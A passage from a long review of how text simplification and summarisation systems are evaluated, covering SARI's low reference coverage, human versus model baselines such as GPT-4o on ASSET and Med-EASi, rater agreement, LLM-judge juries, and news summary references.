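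Cripwell and colleagues tested four systems, and none came first on both simplicity and preserving meaning. Because their metrics needed no references, they could also test the systems on 1,000 ordinary Wikipedia articles, which they could not have done with a score based on Newsela references. They found that a system's balance between the two qualities could reverse on unfamiliar text.

Some measures need only the output. *Profiling German Text Simplification with Interpretable Model-Fingerprints* (2026) counts violations of rules for simple German, such as the use of the passive, and measures readability, average sentence length and how similar neighbouring sentences are. *Document-Level Text Simplification in Estonian Using Large Language Models* combines a similar coherence measure and the Flesch-Kincaid grade with D-SARI, a version of SARI for whole documents that does use references.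 Output-only measures are useful for describing a system's style, but *EASSE* points out that readability formulas give short sentences good scores even if they are ungrammatical or have lost the original meaning.

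## Why a valid human rewrite scores far below the maximum

*MUSS* reports an average SARI score of 44.87 out of 100 for held-out human rewrites on ASSET. Ten references contain only a small part of what competent writers might produce, and a new rewrite gets no credit for a good word that none of the ten writers used. Bad writing is unlikely to be the main cause of the low average, because the writers had passed a simplification test.

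### How much the references cover

Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, tried to measure how likely a reference set is to contain a valid rewrite drawn at random from the ones people would write. They call this probability coverage. If half of all writers would produce the same sentence and the others would each write something different, a set containing only the common sentence has a coverage of 50%.

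Paid Mechanical Turk workers wrote 2,500 simplifications of 47 sentences under the TurkCorpus rules. Forty-five of the sentences got 50 rewrites each, and the other two got 100 and 150. UnseenEst, a program originally developed to estimate how many variants of a gene exist, including undiscovered ones, was then used to estimate how many further rewrites were possible. Its estimates averaged 2,636 different simplifications per sentence.

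The table groups these rewrites by how likely a writer is to produce them. The last column gives the chance that at least one of ten writers produces a given rewrite, which is 1 − (1 − p)^10, where p is the highest probability in the group.

| Probability of the rewrite | Number per sentence | Share of all rewriting | Highest chance of being among ten references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 0.13 | 2% | 100% |
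| 1% to 10% | 4.55 | 12% | 65% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 106.5 | 28% | 10% |
| Below 0.1% | 2,525 | 58% | 1% |

Rewrites with a probability of at least 0.1% make up only 42% of the total. Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives a coverage of at most 13% for ten references, so a new rewrite will not match any of them exactly at least 87% of the time.

The figure of 2,636 could be far off, because nobody in the experiment wrote most of these sentences. But the raw counts also suggest very low coverage. Of the 150 rewrites of one sentence, 126 occurred only once. Under a common statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next rewrite will be new equals the share seen only once, which is 84% here. Even 150 references would therefore cover only about 16% of what people write.

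Some of the rare rewrites are probably bad. Choshen and Abend checked this for the other task they studied, grammatical error correction, in which a program corrects sentences by language learners. Annotators judged even the rarest corrections valid 78% of the time. If the same rate applied to simplifications, each sentence would still have about 2,000 valid ones. The number should be higher under ASSET's rules, which also allow splitting and deletion.

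### What a perfect writer would score

Choshen and Abend then simulated a perfect writer by drawing each output at random from the estimated distribution of valid rewrites. This writer's SARI score was about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it hardly changed with the number of references.

More references don't help, even though SARI accepts an added word if any reference contains it, because each new reference also brings words that the output lacks and new disagreements about what to keep and delete. For example, the ASSET rewrite of the London sentence, "He lived in London. He was a teacher", gets full marks for added words when it is itself the only reference. With the TurkCorpus rewrite as a second reference, its score for additions falls to 0.80 because it doesn't contain "mainly" or "rooted", which the TurkCorpus rewrite added by mistake.

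In the simulation, too, a "lucky" writer who reproduced one of the references word for word scored below the maximum, and the score dropped further as the number of references grew. Choshen and Abend therefore warn against comparing SARI scores based on different numbers of references. In their later experiments they used MAX-SARI, which scores the output against each reference separately and takes the highest score.

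### Why low coverage rewards leaving text alone

Choshen and Abend argue that systems that change little lose a smaller share of their points. Low scores would do little harm if every system lost the same share.

Suppose a system suspects that a phrase needs changing. Let p(detect) be the probability that it is right, and p(correct) the probability that it is right and also finds a valid replacement. If the system keeps the phrase, it gets credit only when the phrase was fine, which has a probability of 1 − p(detect). If it changes the phrase, it gets credit only when the replacement is valid and also in the references, which has a probability of p(correct) × coverage. Keeping the phrase therefore pays better when

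p(correct) × coverage < 1 − p(detect).

Suppose a phrase has an 80% chance of being a problem (p(detect) = 0.8), the system would fix it 60% of the time (p(correct) = 0.6), and coverage is 0.3. The system gets credit with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 if it changes the phrase and 1 − 0.8 = 0.20 if it keeps it, so it should keep it. Changing the phrase gives a higher expected score only if coverage is above one third.

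The incentive is stronger if the measure also penalises changes that the references don't support. If the penalty is half a point per change, changing the phrase scores 0.18 − 0.5 × 0.82, or −0.23, on average.

Choshen and Abend derived this for grammatical errors, which a good corrector always fixes. In simplification, keeping a phrase is often even safer, because many writers leave a moderately difficult word alone. Two of the three human versions of the London sentence keep "practical". But copying the whole input unchanged scores only 20.73 SARI on ASSET, so the best strategy is to make a few safe changes.

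Real grammar correction systems behaved much like this. They made 96% as many corrections to singular and plural nouns as people did, but only 15% as many to verb choice. A wrong plural usually has one obvious correction, while a badly chosen verb might have many possible replacements. Low coverage may not have caused the difference, since verbs may just be harder to correct. If it did, it should affect simplification badly too, because much of simplifying is choosing new words.

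A re-ranking test gives more direct evidence. For each sentence, Choshen and Abend selected the output with the highest MAX-SARI from a neural simplification system's 12 best candidates. This left 50 sentences unchanged with one reference per sentence, but only 29 with eight. The candidates were the same each time, so the extra references must account for the difference. The test only imitates the effect of references on training, but a developer who selects a system by its score makes a similar choice.

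Rozovskaya and Roth (2021), in *How Good (really) are Grammatical Error Correction Systems?*, disputed part of this argument. On 100 English sentences, a system's top-ranked outputs contained 125 edits, compared with 202 in the references, but its tenth-ranked outputs contained 220. They concluded that systems undercorrect only in their first choice. This is still a problem, because the first choice is normally the one users see. The result also fits the original argument, since a system trained on single references should learn to rank outputs with fewer edits highest.

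The incentive is strongest when SARI is itself the training reward. Reinforcement learning usually lets a model learn from any output that earns a good score. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026), which used ASSET data, chose SARI as the reward because Catalan had no reference-free metrics, so the reward still depended on similarity to the references. The paper acknowledges that this removed much of the method's advantage over ordinary training on examples.

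### More references, rescaling and other remedies

Choshen and Abend reject collecting more references as a remedy because so many valid rewrites are rare. In grammar correction, a perfect corrector exactly matched one of 20 references only about half the time, and each further reference raised this by 0.4 percentage points. Even if every new reference added that much, reaching 90% would take another 100 references per sentence.

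Language models have since made extra references easy to produce. In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write ten variants of each reference, telling it, for example, to change the word order or the level of formality. Adding the variants improved the agreement between automatic scores and human ratings in translation, summarisation and image captioning. In one example, three variants raised the BLEU score of a reasonable translation from 0.014 to 0.251. References can therefore improve a ranking even if they don't cover most valid answers.

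Tang and colleagues did not test their method on simplification, where it has an important limitation. Variants of a reference keep its meaning, so they also keep the writer's decisions about what to include. Ten rewordings of "He lived in London. He was a teacher" would not restore the word "practical". Like references edited from machine drafts, the variants might also raise the scores of models with similar wording.

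Another proposal is to report a system's score as a percentage of the human score. Bryant and Ng (2015), in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, had ten people correct the same 50 student essays, then scored each person's corrections against the others' using F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. People averaged 45.91 against one reference and 72.58 against nine. The best system scored 53.47 against nine, or 74% of the human score. Bryant and Ng argued that this percentage is more informative than the raw score, since it is unreasonable to expect a program to score 100 when people don't.

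Choshen and Abend agree that a valid human correction should get the maximum score, but they reject rescaling because low coverage doesn't reduce every score by the same factor. Bryant and Ng's own figures support this. With one reference, the same system reached only 61% of the human score, though its output and the human corrections hadn't changed. Extra references raised the system's score proportionally more than the human score in this case, so low coverage doesn't always improve a system's score relative to the human one.

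Choshen and Abend also object that systems can exceed the human score. With two references, their simulated perfect corrector had an F0.5 of only 42, and two existing systems beat it. But Bryant and Ng's correctors averaged 56.68 with two references. The simulation used crowd workers' corrections of short sentences, while Bryant and Ng used whole essays and mostly experienced correctors. A system scoring 50 would therefore beat the simulated corrector but fall below the average of Bryant and Ng's correctors.

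Rozovskaya and Roth avoid the coverage problem by having a person correct the system's own output and using the result as the reference. In one example, a learner wrote that the actors "had a great performance". The existing reference changed "had" to "gave", while the system's tenth-ranked output used "performed very well" instead. This output needed no correction, but it got no credit for the phrase under the existing reference. Across the 100 English sentences, these new references raised the F0.5 of the tenth-ranked outputs from 34.9 to 71.3 and that of the top-ranked outputs from 58.4 to 77.8.

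These scores are probably closer to the outputs' real quality, but the method is expensive because someone has to edit every output. It may also overrate the outputs, since editors who make as few changes as possible will leave wording that is merely acceptable.

Removing the references from SARI doesn't help much. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* reports a variant that uses no references and omits the usual score for kept words. This variant gave GPT-4o-mini's drafts 46.76 and the expert-edited versions 33.72, although the drafts were much closer to the source. The researchers treat these figures as a description of the edits, not a measure of quality.

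*Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (Liu, Nam and colleagues, 2025) replaced references with a panel of seven LLM judges, which avoids the coverage problem. The judges usually preferred the output of larger models, but the benchmark contained only model output, so this doesn't show how they would rank human writing against a model's.

### Human and model scores on ASSET and Med-EASi

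*Redefining Simplicity* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human references on ASSET and on Med-EASi, a collection of short medical texts simplified for lay readers. The table shows some of the results.

| Output | ASSET: SARI | ASSET: BERTScore | ASSET: LENS | Med-EASi: SARI | Med-EASi: BERTScore | Med-EASi: LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 45.27 | 78.89 | 65.58 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 65.89 |
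| MUSS | 44.90 | 77.71 | 69.23 | 35.12 | 43.07 | 59.12 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 46.20 | 82.90 | 72.44 | 38.91 | 40.50 | 66.57 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 47.27 | 79.80 | 74.64 | 39.55 | 39.41 | 69.12 |
| GPT-4o | 49.20 | 86.38 | 72.28 | 40.81 | 39.89 | 65.92 |

Qiang and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the human scores. The figures almost certainly come from *BLESS* (Kew, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 44 language models. Its human scores match theirs to two decimal places on every measure, and they also took results for older models from it. For each ASSET sentence, Kew and colleagues picked one of the ten references at random and scored it against the other nine.

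The models could presumably be scored against all ten references, but this would probably make little difference, because the simulated perfect writer's SARI hardly changed with the number of references. The random choice doesn't seem to matter much either. *MUSS* reports an average human score of 44.87 over all ten references, and *An Unsupervised Method for Building Sentence Simplification Corpora in Multiple Languages* (2021) reports 45.14. GPT-4o's lead of about four points is much larger than these differences. If the human score were the top of the scale, GPT-4o would be at 109%, and even Gemma 2, with only two billion parameters, would be at 102%.

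A model can get such a score by making the choices that are most common among human writers. Suppose 40% of writers replace "chiefly" with "mainly", and the other 60% are evenly divided among twelve equally good alternatives. A model that always writes "mainly" will find it in at least one of nine references 99% of the time. Each alternative appears in at least one only 37% of the time. A randomly chosen human writer therefore finds a match in

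0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.62,

or 62% of cases. The model's advantage is large, though its word is no better than the others. SARI also gives more credit for keeping or deleting what most of the references keep or delete, which again favours typical choices.

Qiang and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4o's rewrites are typical in this sense. GPT-4o had some help in matching ASSET's writers, because its prompt included nearly the same instructions they were given and three examples from the dataset. The references have also been public since 2020, so some of them may have been in its training data.

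An unusual rewrite may also be the most useful for a particular reader. *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation* (2025), a paper on public health information, points out that the right simplification depends on what readers know and expect. A writer who explains a medical term for a specific community may use words that none of the references contain.

Evidence from an earlier model also suggests that a higher SARI score doesn't necessarily mean better writing. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT, scored 47.69 in *BLESS*, more than two points above the human references. But when people rated outputs for 100 ASSET sentences in *Sentence Simplification via Large Language Models* (2023), they rated ChatGPT about as highly as the human writers. Qiang and colleagues also ran a separate preference test for GPT-4o.

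Whether a system outscores people can also depend on the reference set. In *MUSS*, the older system ACCESS scored 41.38 on TurkCorpus, above the human score of 40.04, but 40.13 on ASSET, below the human score of 44.87. The two datasets have the same source sentences, and ACCESS's outputs have the same average reading grade on both, so the outputs are apparently the same too. Volunteers rated these outputs below ASSET's human rewrites on meaning, fluency and simplicity, though the confidence intervals overlap on all three.

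On Newsela, held-out human rewrites scored 60.11 in *BLESS*, far above the 41.24 of the best system, MUSS. Kew and colleagues conclude that even the best language models could not match the professional editors. However, the four references for each Newsela sentence come from versions of the same article at different reading levels. Neighbouring levels probably share a lot of wording, which would raise the score of a held-out version. An editor who hadn't seen the other versions would probably score lower.

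The human references score 100.00 on Med-EASi because the dataset has only one reference for each source, so each reference was compared with itself. SARI and BERTScore give the maximum score for a perfect match. LENS, which doesn't require a perfect match, scores the human references and GPT-4o almost equally, at 65.89 and 65.92. A second human writer would probably get a SARI much closer to GPT-4o's 40.81 than to 100, since Choshen and Abend's perfect writer scored only about 45 regardless of the number of references.

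## Rating human and machine simplifications side by side

People who rate a rewrite directly can give full marks to a good word that none of the references contain, so acceptable words missing from the references don't affect their scores. The result still depends on who wrote the human versions and how much the raters agree.

### Which human the system has to beat

Maddela and colleagues had people rate human and machine simplifications together for two sets of sentences, known as SimpEval. The first set has 100 Wikipedia sentences from TurkCorpus and ASSET, with 24 versions of each sentence and five ratings per version. The second has the 60 long sentences from late 2022, with six versions of each and three ratings per version. The researchers chose recent sentences so that GPT-3.5 was unlikely to have seen them in training. These newer sentences average 38.5 tokens (words and punctuation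 marks), about twice as many as the older ones.

The raters were university students who had completed a tutorial and two practice sessions. They saw the versions of a sentence in one list, grouped by whether each mainly split, shortened or reworded the source, with the changes highlighted. They could move similar versions next to each other before giving each an overall score from 0 to 100.

| Version | 100 older sentences | 60 sentences from 2022 |
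|---|---|---|
| ASSET rewrites (two per sentence) | 86.7 and 86.1 | |
| Rewrites by trained students (two per sentence) | | 81.9 and 81.6 |
| MUSS | 84.5 | 70.7 |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 82.8 | 65.0 |
| GPT-3.5 with five examples | | 79.6 |
| GPT-3.5 without examples | | 75.3 |
| TurkCorpus rewrite | 79.5 | |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 78.4 | |
| Unchanged source | 76.8 | |

On the older sentences, five systems scored higher than the TurkCorpus rewrites, but none scored higher than the ASSET rewrites. The TurkCorpus rewrites scored less than three points above the unchanged source. The workers who wrote them could not delete anything or split sentences, and the raters did not allow for this when they scored overall quality. A system may therefore have beaten these rewrites because it was free to delete and split.

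MUSS was about two points behind the ASSET writers on the older sentences and eleven points behind the students on the newer ones. The gap probably grew mainly because the newer sentences are longer, but the human writers also changed, so we can't tell from the ratings how much each change contributed. The students also came from the same in-house group as the raters, so even if nobody rated their own work, writers and raters may have shared ideas about what a good simplification looks like.

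A human score from one round of rating can't serve as the baseline for another. In a later round on the 2022 sentences, without human versions, GPT-3.5 with five examples averaged 92.7, up from 79.6 in the earlier round. GPT-4 averaged 93.6, well above the students' earlier 82, but GPT-3.5's new score was almost as far above it. The raters may have been more generous because the weakest systems were no longer in the list.

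### GPT-4o against human references

For each of four tasks, Qiang and colleagues asked three graduate students who were not native English speakers to choose between GPT-4o's output and a human reference. The students judged 100 randomly chosen items per task and could see the source. The table shows the average number of items, out of 100, on which a judge preferred GPT-4o's output. For single words, the first column of figures shows accuracy, which covers both ease and meaning.

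| Task | Source of the references | Faithfulness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing difficult words | TSAR-2022 | 58.3 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| Simplifying sentences | ASSET | 58.7 | 44.3 | 59.3 |
| Simplifying syntax | WebSplit | 79.3 | 86.3 | 84.7 |
| Simplifying documents | Newsela | 52.3 | 65.7 | 63.7 |

The result for sentences resembles the separate ratings of GPT-3.5 in SimpEval, where the model did better on meaning and the human writers did better on simplicity. Here the judges preferred GPT-4o overall even though they found its version simpler in fewer than half the cases, so they must have weighed meaning heavily. Judges choosing a text for a reader with aphasia might weigh the two qualities differently and prefer the human version.

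With only 100 items, some of these leads are uncertain. If the 100 choices were independent, the 95% margin of error around 59.3 would be about 10 points, which just reaches 50. Using three judges would reduce the margin to about 6 points if all their judgments were independent, but they judged the same items, so it may be wider. The results for documents and syntax are clear even with the 10-point margin. The overall lead for sentences is likely but not certain, and the lead for single words could easily be chance.

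Qiang and colleagues don't mention a "no difference" option. Even if there was one, GPT-4o won overall on sentences, because the human versions can have won at most 40.7 items. On simplicity, the human versions won 55.7 items to GPT-4o's 44.3 if there were no ties, but with 12 ties the two would be almost level.

Forcing raters to choose between two texts can make a weak preference look stronger than it is. Suppose raters prefer the model's text in 40 of 100 comparisons, prefer the human text in 16, and see no difference in 44. If they had to choose and those 44 split evenly, the model would win 62 comparisons, and the result would no longer show that raters had no preference in nearly half of the 100. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* avoids this problem by letting readers answer "no difference".

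Qiang and colleagues don't say whether they hid which text came from GPT-4o or varied the order of the texts. Cohen and colleagues did both when they compared prompted and fine-tuned models. Their 13 raters each judged 20 pairs and could answer "same", though the instructions discouraged this if they had any preference. That design would suit a comparison with human text, which their study didn't include.

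The quality of the references also varied between tasks. GPT-4o's biggest win was on WebSplit. Researchers extracted that dataset's more than 1.4 million pairs from an existing corpus of texts about database facts. Nobody could have written that many simplifications by hand for the purpose, so the 84.7 doesn't show that GPT-4o is better than a person asked to split a sentence.

For documents, Qiang and colleagues don't say which of the four Newsela versions the judges saw. The choice matters because the least simplified version may be barely simpler than the source, while the most simplified may omit nearly half of the source's sentences. GPT-4o was instructed to keep the meaning as far as possible and not to write a summary. Its large lead on simplicity and small lead on faithfulness would make sense if the judges compared it with one of the less simplified versions, but this is a guess.

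### Specialists as writers and judges

ASSET's writers were crowd workers who had passed a short test. A comparison with people who simplify texts for a living would be better evidence of whether a model can replace them, but few such comparisons exist.

In *How AI and Humans Simplify Text Differently* (2026), Hasebe and Lee compared 420 news articles from the Japanese broadcaster NHK with human and GPT-4 simplifications. The originals averaged 598 morphemes (the smallest units of meaning), the GPT-4 versions 332 and the human versions 205. The GPT-4 versions also had the highest readability score, at 3.69, compared with 2.97 for the human versions and 1.33 for the originals. They kept more of the content than the human versions but were no harder to read by this measure. The score comes from a formula, so it doesn't show which version readers would prefer or whether the human editors were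 right to cut so much.

*ChatGPT-4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain-Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* reports a blinded, randomised trial. Cochrane reviews combine the evidence from medical studies, and each has a summary for the public. Eleven laypeople and two assessors from Cochrane rated ChatGPT-4o's summaries significantly higher than the human-written ones for information, readability and level of detail, with a median readability score two points higher. Assessors who disliked the level of detail in ChatGPT-4o's summaries mostly found them too superficial, while complaints about the human summaries were split more evenly between too much detail and too little.

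The human writers in this trial were researchers, who know the subject but may have little practice in writing for the public. Assessors each rated between 4 and 36 summaries, with a median of 6, so the most active assessors may have strongly influenced the result.

Machine-written summaries can also rate higher for accuracy than those by researchers. In *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research*, two raters checked 204 original lay summaries and ChatGPT-4's versions. The first rater gave full marks for accuracy to 71% of the originals and 82% of the versions ChatGPT-4 wrote from a simple prompt. The second gave full marks to 62% and 79%.

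In *Evaluating LLM-based Text Simplification for German* (Carrer, Säuberli and colleagues, 2026), specialists in Easy Language, a form of German for people with reading difficulties, assessed the output of GPT-4o and a commercial system, capito.ai, and post-editors corrected it. Editing the output was about 30% more productive than simplifying the text entirely by hand. This is good evidence that the systems are useful to professionals, but a draft can save an editor time and still be worse than what the editor would have written alone. The participant groups differed substantially in how they perceived and understood the texts, so specialists' assessments can't simply replace those of readers.

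The study appeared in May 2026, but GPT-4o dates from 2024. Current models would probably do at least as well as GPT-4o, but there seems to be no published test comparing a 2026 model with professional simplifiers.

### How far raters agree

Agreement between the SimpEval raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.70 on the older sentences and 0.32 on the newer ones. Maddela and colleagues attribute the difference partly to GPT-3.5, whose output was close in quality to the human versions.

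Such a fall doesn't require the raters to become less careful. An agreement index depends on how much the texts differ as well as on how much the raters do. In simplified form,

agreement = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance between raters of the same text).

Suppose different raters' scores for the same text have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the quality of the texts has a standard deviation of 15 points, agreement is 225/325, or 0.69. If that standard deviation is only 7, agreement is 49/149, or 0.33. The system averages in SimpEval ranged from 35 (for sentences with some of their words scrambled) to 87 in the first set, but only from 65 to 82 in the second. Agreement is therefore likely to fall as models approach the human writers, which is when evaluators most need precise ratings.

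Liu and colleagues calculated intraclass correlations, which estimate how reliable a single rater's scores are. The correlation was 0.23 for the newer SimpEval set. For an older set of Newsela simplifications, it was 0.21 for meaning, 0.15 for fluency and 0.05 for simplicity.

Averaging over more raters helps. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

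With r = 0.23, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.47, and it takes 14 raters to reach 0.80, a common target. For simplicity on the Newsela set, reaching that target would take about 70. Averages over many sentences are more reliable than the score for any one sentence, and each version in the newer SimpEval set has 180 ratings. This makes the large gap between MUSS and the students convincing. The students' lead of about two points over GPT-3.5 is much less certain, particularly because a larger sample doesn't remove a preference that all the raters share.

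Some disagreement comes from the scale itself. *When the Scale is Unclear* (Stodden, 2021) looks at ratings of "simplifications" identical to their sources. All the raters should give such a pair the same simplicity score, since nothing has changed. On a scale from −2 to +2, the three experts who rated outputs for an earlier study by Sulem and colleagues almost always chose 0.

The crowd workers who rated ASSET scored from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the new sentence was easier to understand. For each pair of identical sentences, about half chose the bottom of the scale and nearly all the others chose the middle. In two related datasets, 16 workers rated more than one identical pair. Six stayed close to 0, five stayed close to 50, and the other five gave considerably different scores to different pairs.

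Two workers who agree about every text can appear to disagree if one uses 0 for "no simpler" and the other uses 50. This misunderstanding can also affect the human baseline, because about a sixth of TurkCorpus rewrites are exact copies, which would get 0 from some workers and 50 from others. Maddela and colleagues adjusted the ratings for each rater's average and spread, which corrects for raters who are generally harsh or generous but not for a rater who starts interpreting the scale differently halfway through.

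Agreement between raters remains low in recent work. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026), a study of simplification between English and French, reports a weighted kappa of 0.22 for simplicity, 0.19 for added information and 0.36 for removed information.

Wu and Arase argue that general ratings are hard to interpret, and that the 21 edit types in SALSA are too complicated for annotators to apply consistently. They used seven types of error instead. Four are changes to words or structure that either make the sentence harder or alter its meaning, and the other three are confused references, repetition and invented content. Annotators also had to discuss their disagreements. Wu and Arase compared GPT-4 with an older system and didn't include human writers, but the method would work for both human and machine simplifications. Unlike a single score, it would show what a model does better or worse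 than people.

### A jury of language models

Liu and colleagues suspected that the low agreement came partly from poor test material and vague instructions, so they built a new benchmark, SynthSimpliEval. Its 260 source sentences are the 60 from SimpEval and 200 technical ones that a language model wrote on subjects from accounting to theatre. Four versions of Llama 3, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, simplified each sentence for elementary school children. Three experts in language processing rated 80 of the 1,040 results on a scale of 1 to 5.

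The expert raters' intraclass correlation was 0.67, far above the figures for the older sets. Clearer instructions and the raters' expertise may have helped, but the texts also differed more in quality, which makes it easier to agree on which is better. For example, one source sentence explains that chemical plants need strong cybersecurity if they adopt advanced payment systems. The smallest model wrote that "using advanced payment systems in factories helps keep the important things safe", which wrongly presents the payment systems as a protection instead of a risk. The largest model correctly wrote that such plants need "strong protection for our computers and money information".

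Liu and colleagues had seven LLM judges, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, rate all 1,040 texts. Each judge read the source and the simplification, wrote a short assessment of simplicity, meaning and fluency, and gave a score from 1 to 5. The final score was the average of the seven. They excluded Llama models because language models tend to score their own output higher.

The judges' intraclass correlation was 0.62 on the new benchmark but only 0.32 on SimpEval. Because the judges were the same, the difference must come from the texts. On the Newsela set, the judges reached about 0.65 on each quality, while people barely agreed. Those texts evidently differ in ways that a consistent judge can detect, so the human raters or their instructions probably caused much of the disagreement.

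Even high agreement among model judges is poor evidence that people would agree with them, because the models can make the same mistakes. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer research, had language models and human experts rank summaries by relevance. The weighted kappa was 0.36 among the models, 0.11 among the experts and 0.16 between the two groups.

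Some of the jury's standards are also unusual. The jury is told to judge how hard the text is for children to read, which would put a rewrite for adult learners at a disadvantage. It is also told to give an unchanged copy of the source about 3 out of 5. In an example answer in the prompt, a simplification also gets 3, even though it says an animal moves away from the river bed when in the source it sinks back to it. These standards could favour a copy over an easier rewrite with a small flaw.

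Liu and colleagues had no true quality scores for the 1,040 texts, so they assumed that larger models simplify better and checked whether a metric ranked the texts by model size. The experts' ratings support this assumption: their rank correlation with model size was 0.76. But that correlation is based on only 20 source sentences and one family of models.

The ratings from Maddela and colleagues show that model size can matter much less. Three sizes of T5 averaged 82.2, 81.9 and 82.8 on the older sentences, although the largest has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Control-T5, which adds controls over length and vocabulary to the smallest of these models, scored 84.7. Newer models aren't reliably better at every part of the task either. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of 31 studies, found that GPT-4 did not consistently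 beat GPT-3.5 at reaching a given reading level.

Model size may also be a better guide to how well a model preserves meaning than to how simply it writes. The larger Llama models scored lower for simplicity on both the Flesch-Kincaid formula and SLE. Liu and colleagues treat this as a failure of the metrics, but the smallest models may have written simpler text, because they dropped or garbled the difficult ideas. A single overall score can't distinguish between these explanations.

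The argument is also partly circular. Liu and colleagues used the correlation with model size to choose the jury's prompt, then used the same correlation to show that the jury outperforms existing metrics. The experts' ratings are the only independent check.

Liu and colleagues don't report how the jury scored human rewrites. Testing the jury on some would be easy, since 60 of the benchmark's source sentences already have two human rewrites each in SimpEval. Human raters slightly preferred the students' rewrites of those sentences to GPT-3.5's, so if the jury scored the students' lower, that would suggest the judges favour machine text.

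### What a fair human baseline requires

Other fields have more experience comparing people and machines. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examines human baselines for language understanding tests, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Workers' pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour across tasks. Some baselines combined several workers' answers by majority vote, so their scores describe neither a typical person nor the best one.

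The human writers in a simplification comparison should first of all suit the claim being tested. Crowd workers are a reasonable baseline for the claim that a model writes better than crowd workers, but a claim about professionals requires hiring professionals at normal pay and giving them enough time. The writers and the model should have the same instructions, including the intended reader, the same number of attempts, and the same sources of information. If their sources differ, a model that knows the name of a Romanian president will appear to write better than a person who could not look it up.

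Research on translation offers a model for comparing human and machine simplifications. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), professional translators with at least three years of experience compared a machine translation with a professional one, and could rate them as equal. Some saw the source and judged which translation expressed its meaning better. Others saw only the translations and judged which was better English. Evaluations of simplification would benefit from separating these two judgements as well, because people who need a simplified text normally read it without the source. Whether readers understand the text is a separate question, and *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (2025) tests this alongside their preferences.

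The amount of context raters see can also change the result. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports that when raters judged whole documents for meaning, they preferred the human translation in 52% of comparisons and the machine's in 37%, with 11% ties. The machine did better when raters saw isolated sentences. In simplification, too, raters who see only single sentences can't tell whether a writer explained a term earlier or repaired a pronoun after a cut. But GPT-4o's lead over the references was slightly larger for documents than for sentences, so more context doesn't always favor people.

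A fair test also has to be large enough. Evaluators need about 200 independent judgments, not counting ties, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60% to 40%. For 55% to 45%, they need nearly 800. Several ratings of the same text don't count as independent judgments, so adding new source texts is usually better than adding raters for the old ones. A test of 100 items can detect a large difference, but finding no difference is weak evidence that people and models write equally well.

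Finally, readers need to know how the human and machine conditions differed. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to report these differences, what resources the participants could use, and how they performed. It asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why and give another point of comparison. Researchers studying simplification could meet these requirements in a paragraph. They would also need to say which human version the judges saw when a source has more than one.

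## Human summaries as the comparison for machine summaries

Summarising requires deciding what to leave out of a whole article, so two good summaries can differ even more than two good simplifications. Researchers also compare model output with summaries by very different writers, from journalists writing for a website to freelancers hired for the experiment.

### How people turn an article into a summary

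In *Cut and Paste Based Text Summarization*, Jing and McKeown (2000) compared 30 news, legal and medical articles with summaries written by professionals. Nearly all the summaries reused text from the articles, and the researchers identified six operations that turn article sentences into summary sentences.

| Operation | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Cuts words, phrases or clauses | "a new and potentially revolutionary device" becomes "a device" |
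| Combination | Merges material from several sentences | One summary sentence draws on four article sentences |
| Syntactic transformation | Changes the grammar | The subject moves from the end of a sentence to the front |
| Rewording | Replaces a phrase with an equivalent | "point out" becomes "note" |
| Generalisation or specification | Makes a description broader or more exact | An official's title gains the official's name |
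| Reordering | Changes the order of sentences | The article's last sentence opens the summary |

The "device" in the first row is the V-chip, which lets parents block television programmes. The writer also cut a clause about when it would arrive, which took the sentence from 32 words to 18. This 44% reduction matches the average for 500 sentences that professionals had shortened.

These operations resemble the edits people make when they simplify, but summarisers more often work across several sentences. Some summary sentences have no clear origin in the article. In 300 other summaries, a program that traces phrases back to the article classed 19% of the sentences as written from scratch.

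Professionals disagree about how much to copy. Jing and McKeown cite a 1924 schoolbook that tells students to use their own words, and a 1998 study in which professional abstractors stayed close to the author's text to avoid inventing anything. Rewording can introduce errors. One professional replaced "fits squarely into" with "hits the head on the nail in", reversing the idiom "hits the nail on the head".

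### Summaries that news sites wrote for another purpose

Training a summariser traditionally took hundreds of thousands of examples, far more than researchers could pay people to write, so they used text that news sites had already published. The references in the CNN/DailyMail dataset are the bullet-point highlights that accompany articles on the two sites. In XSum, the reference is the bold opening of a BBC article, and the standard version of the dataset removes this opening from the article.

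In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) tested the quality of these references. For 100 articles from each dataset, three Mechanical Turk workers rated each summary. They judged faithfulness by answering yes or no to whether the article supported the summary, and they rated coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The table includes Pegasus, a summariser trained on references like these, and Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

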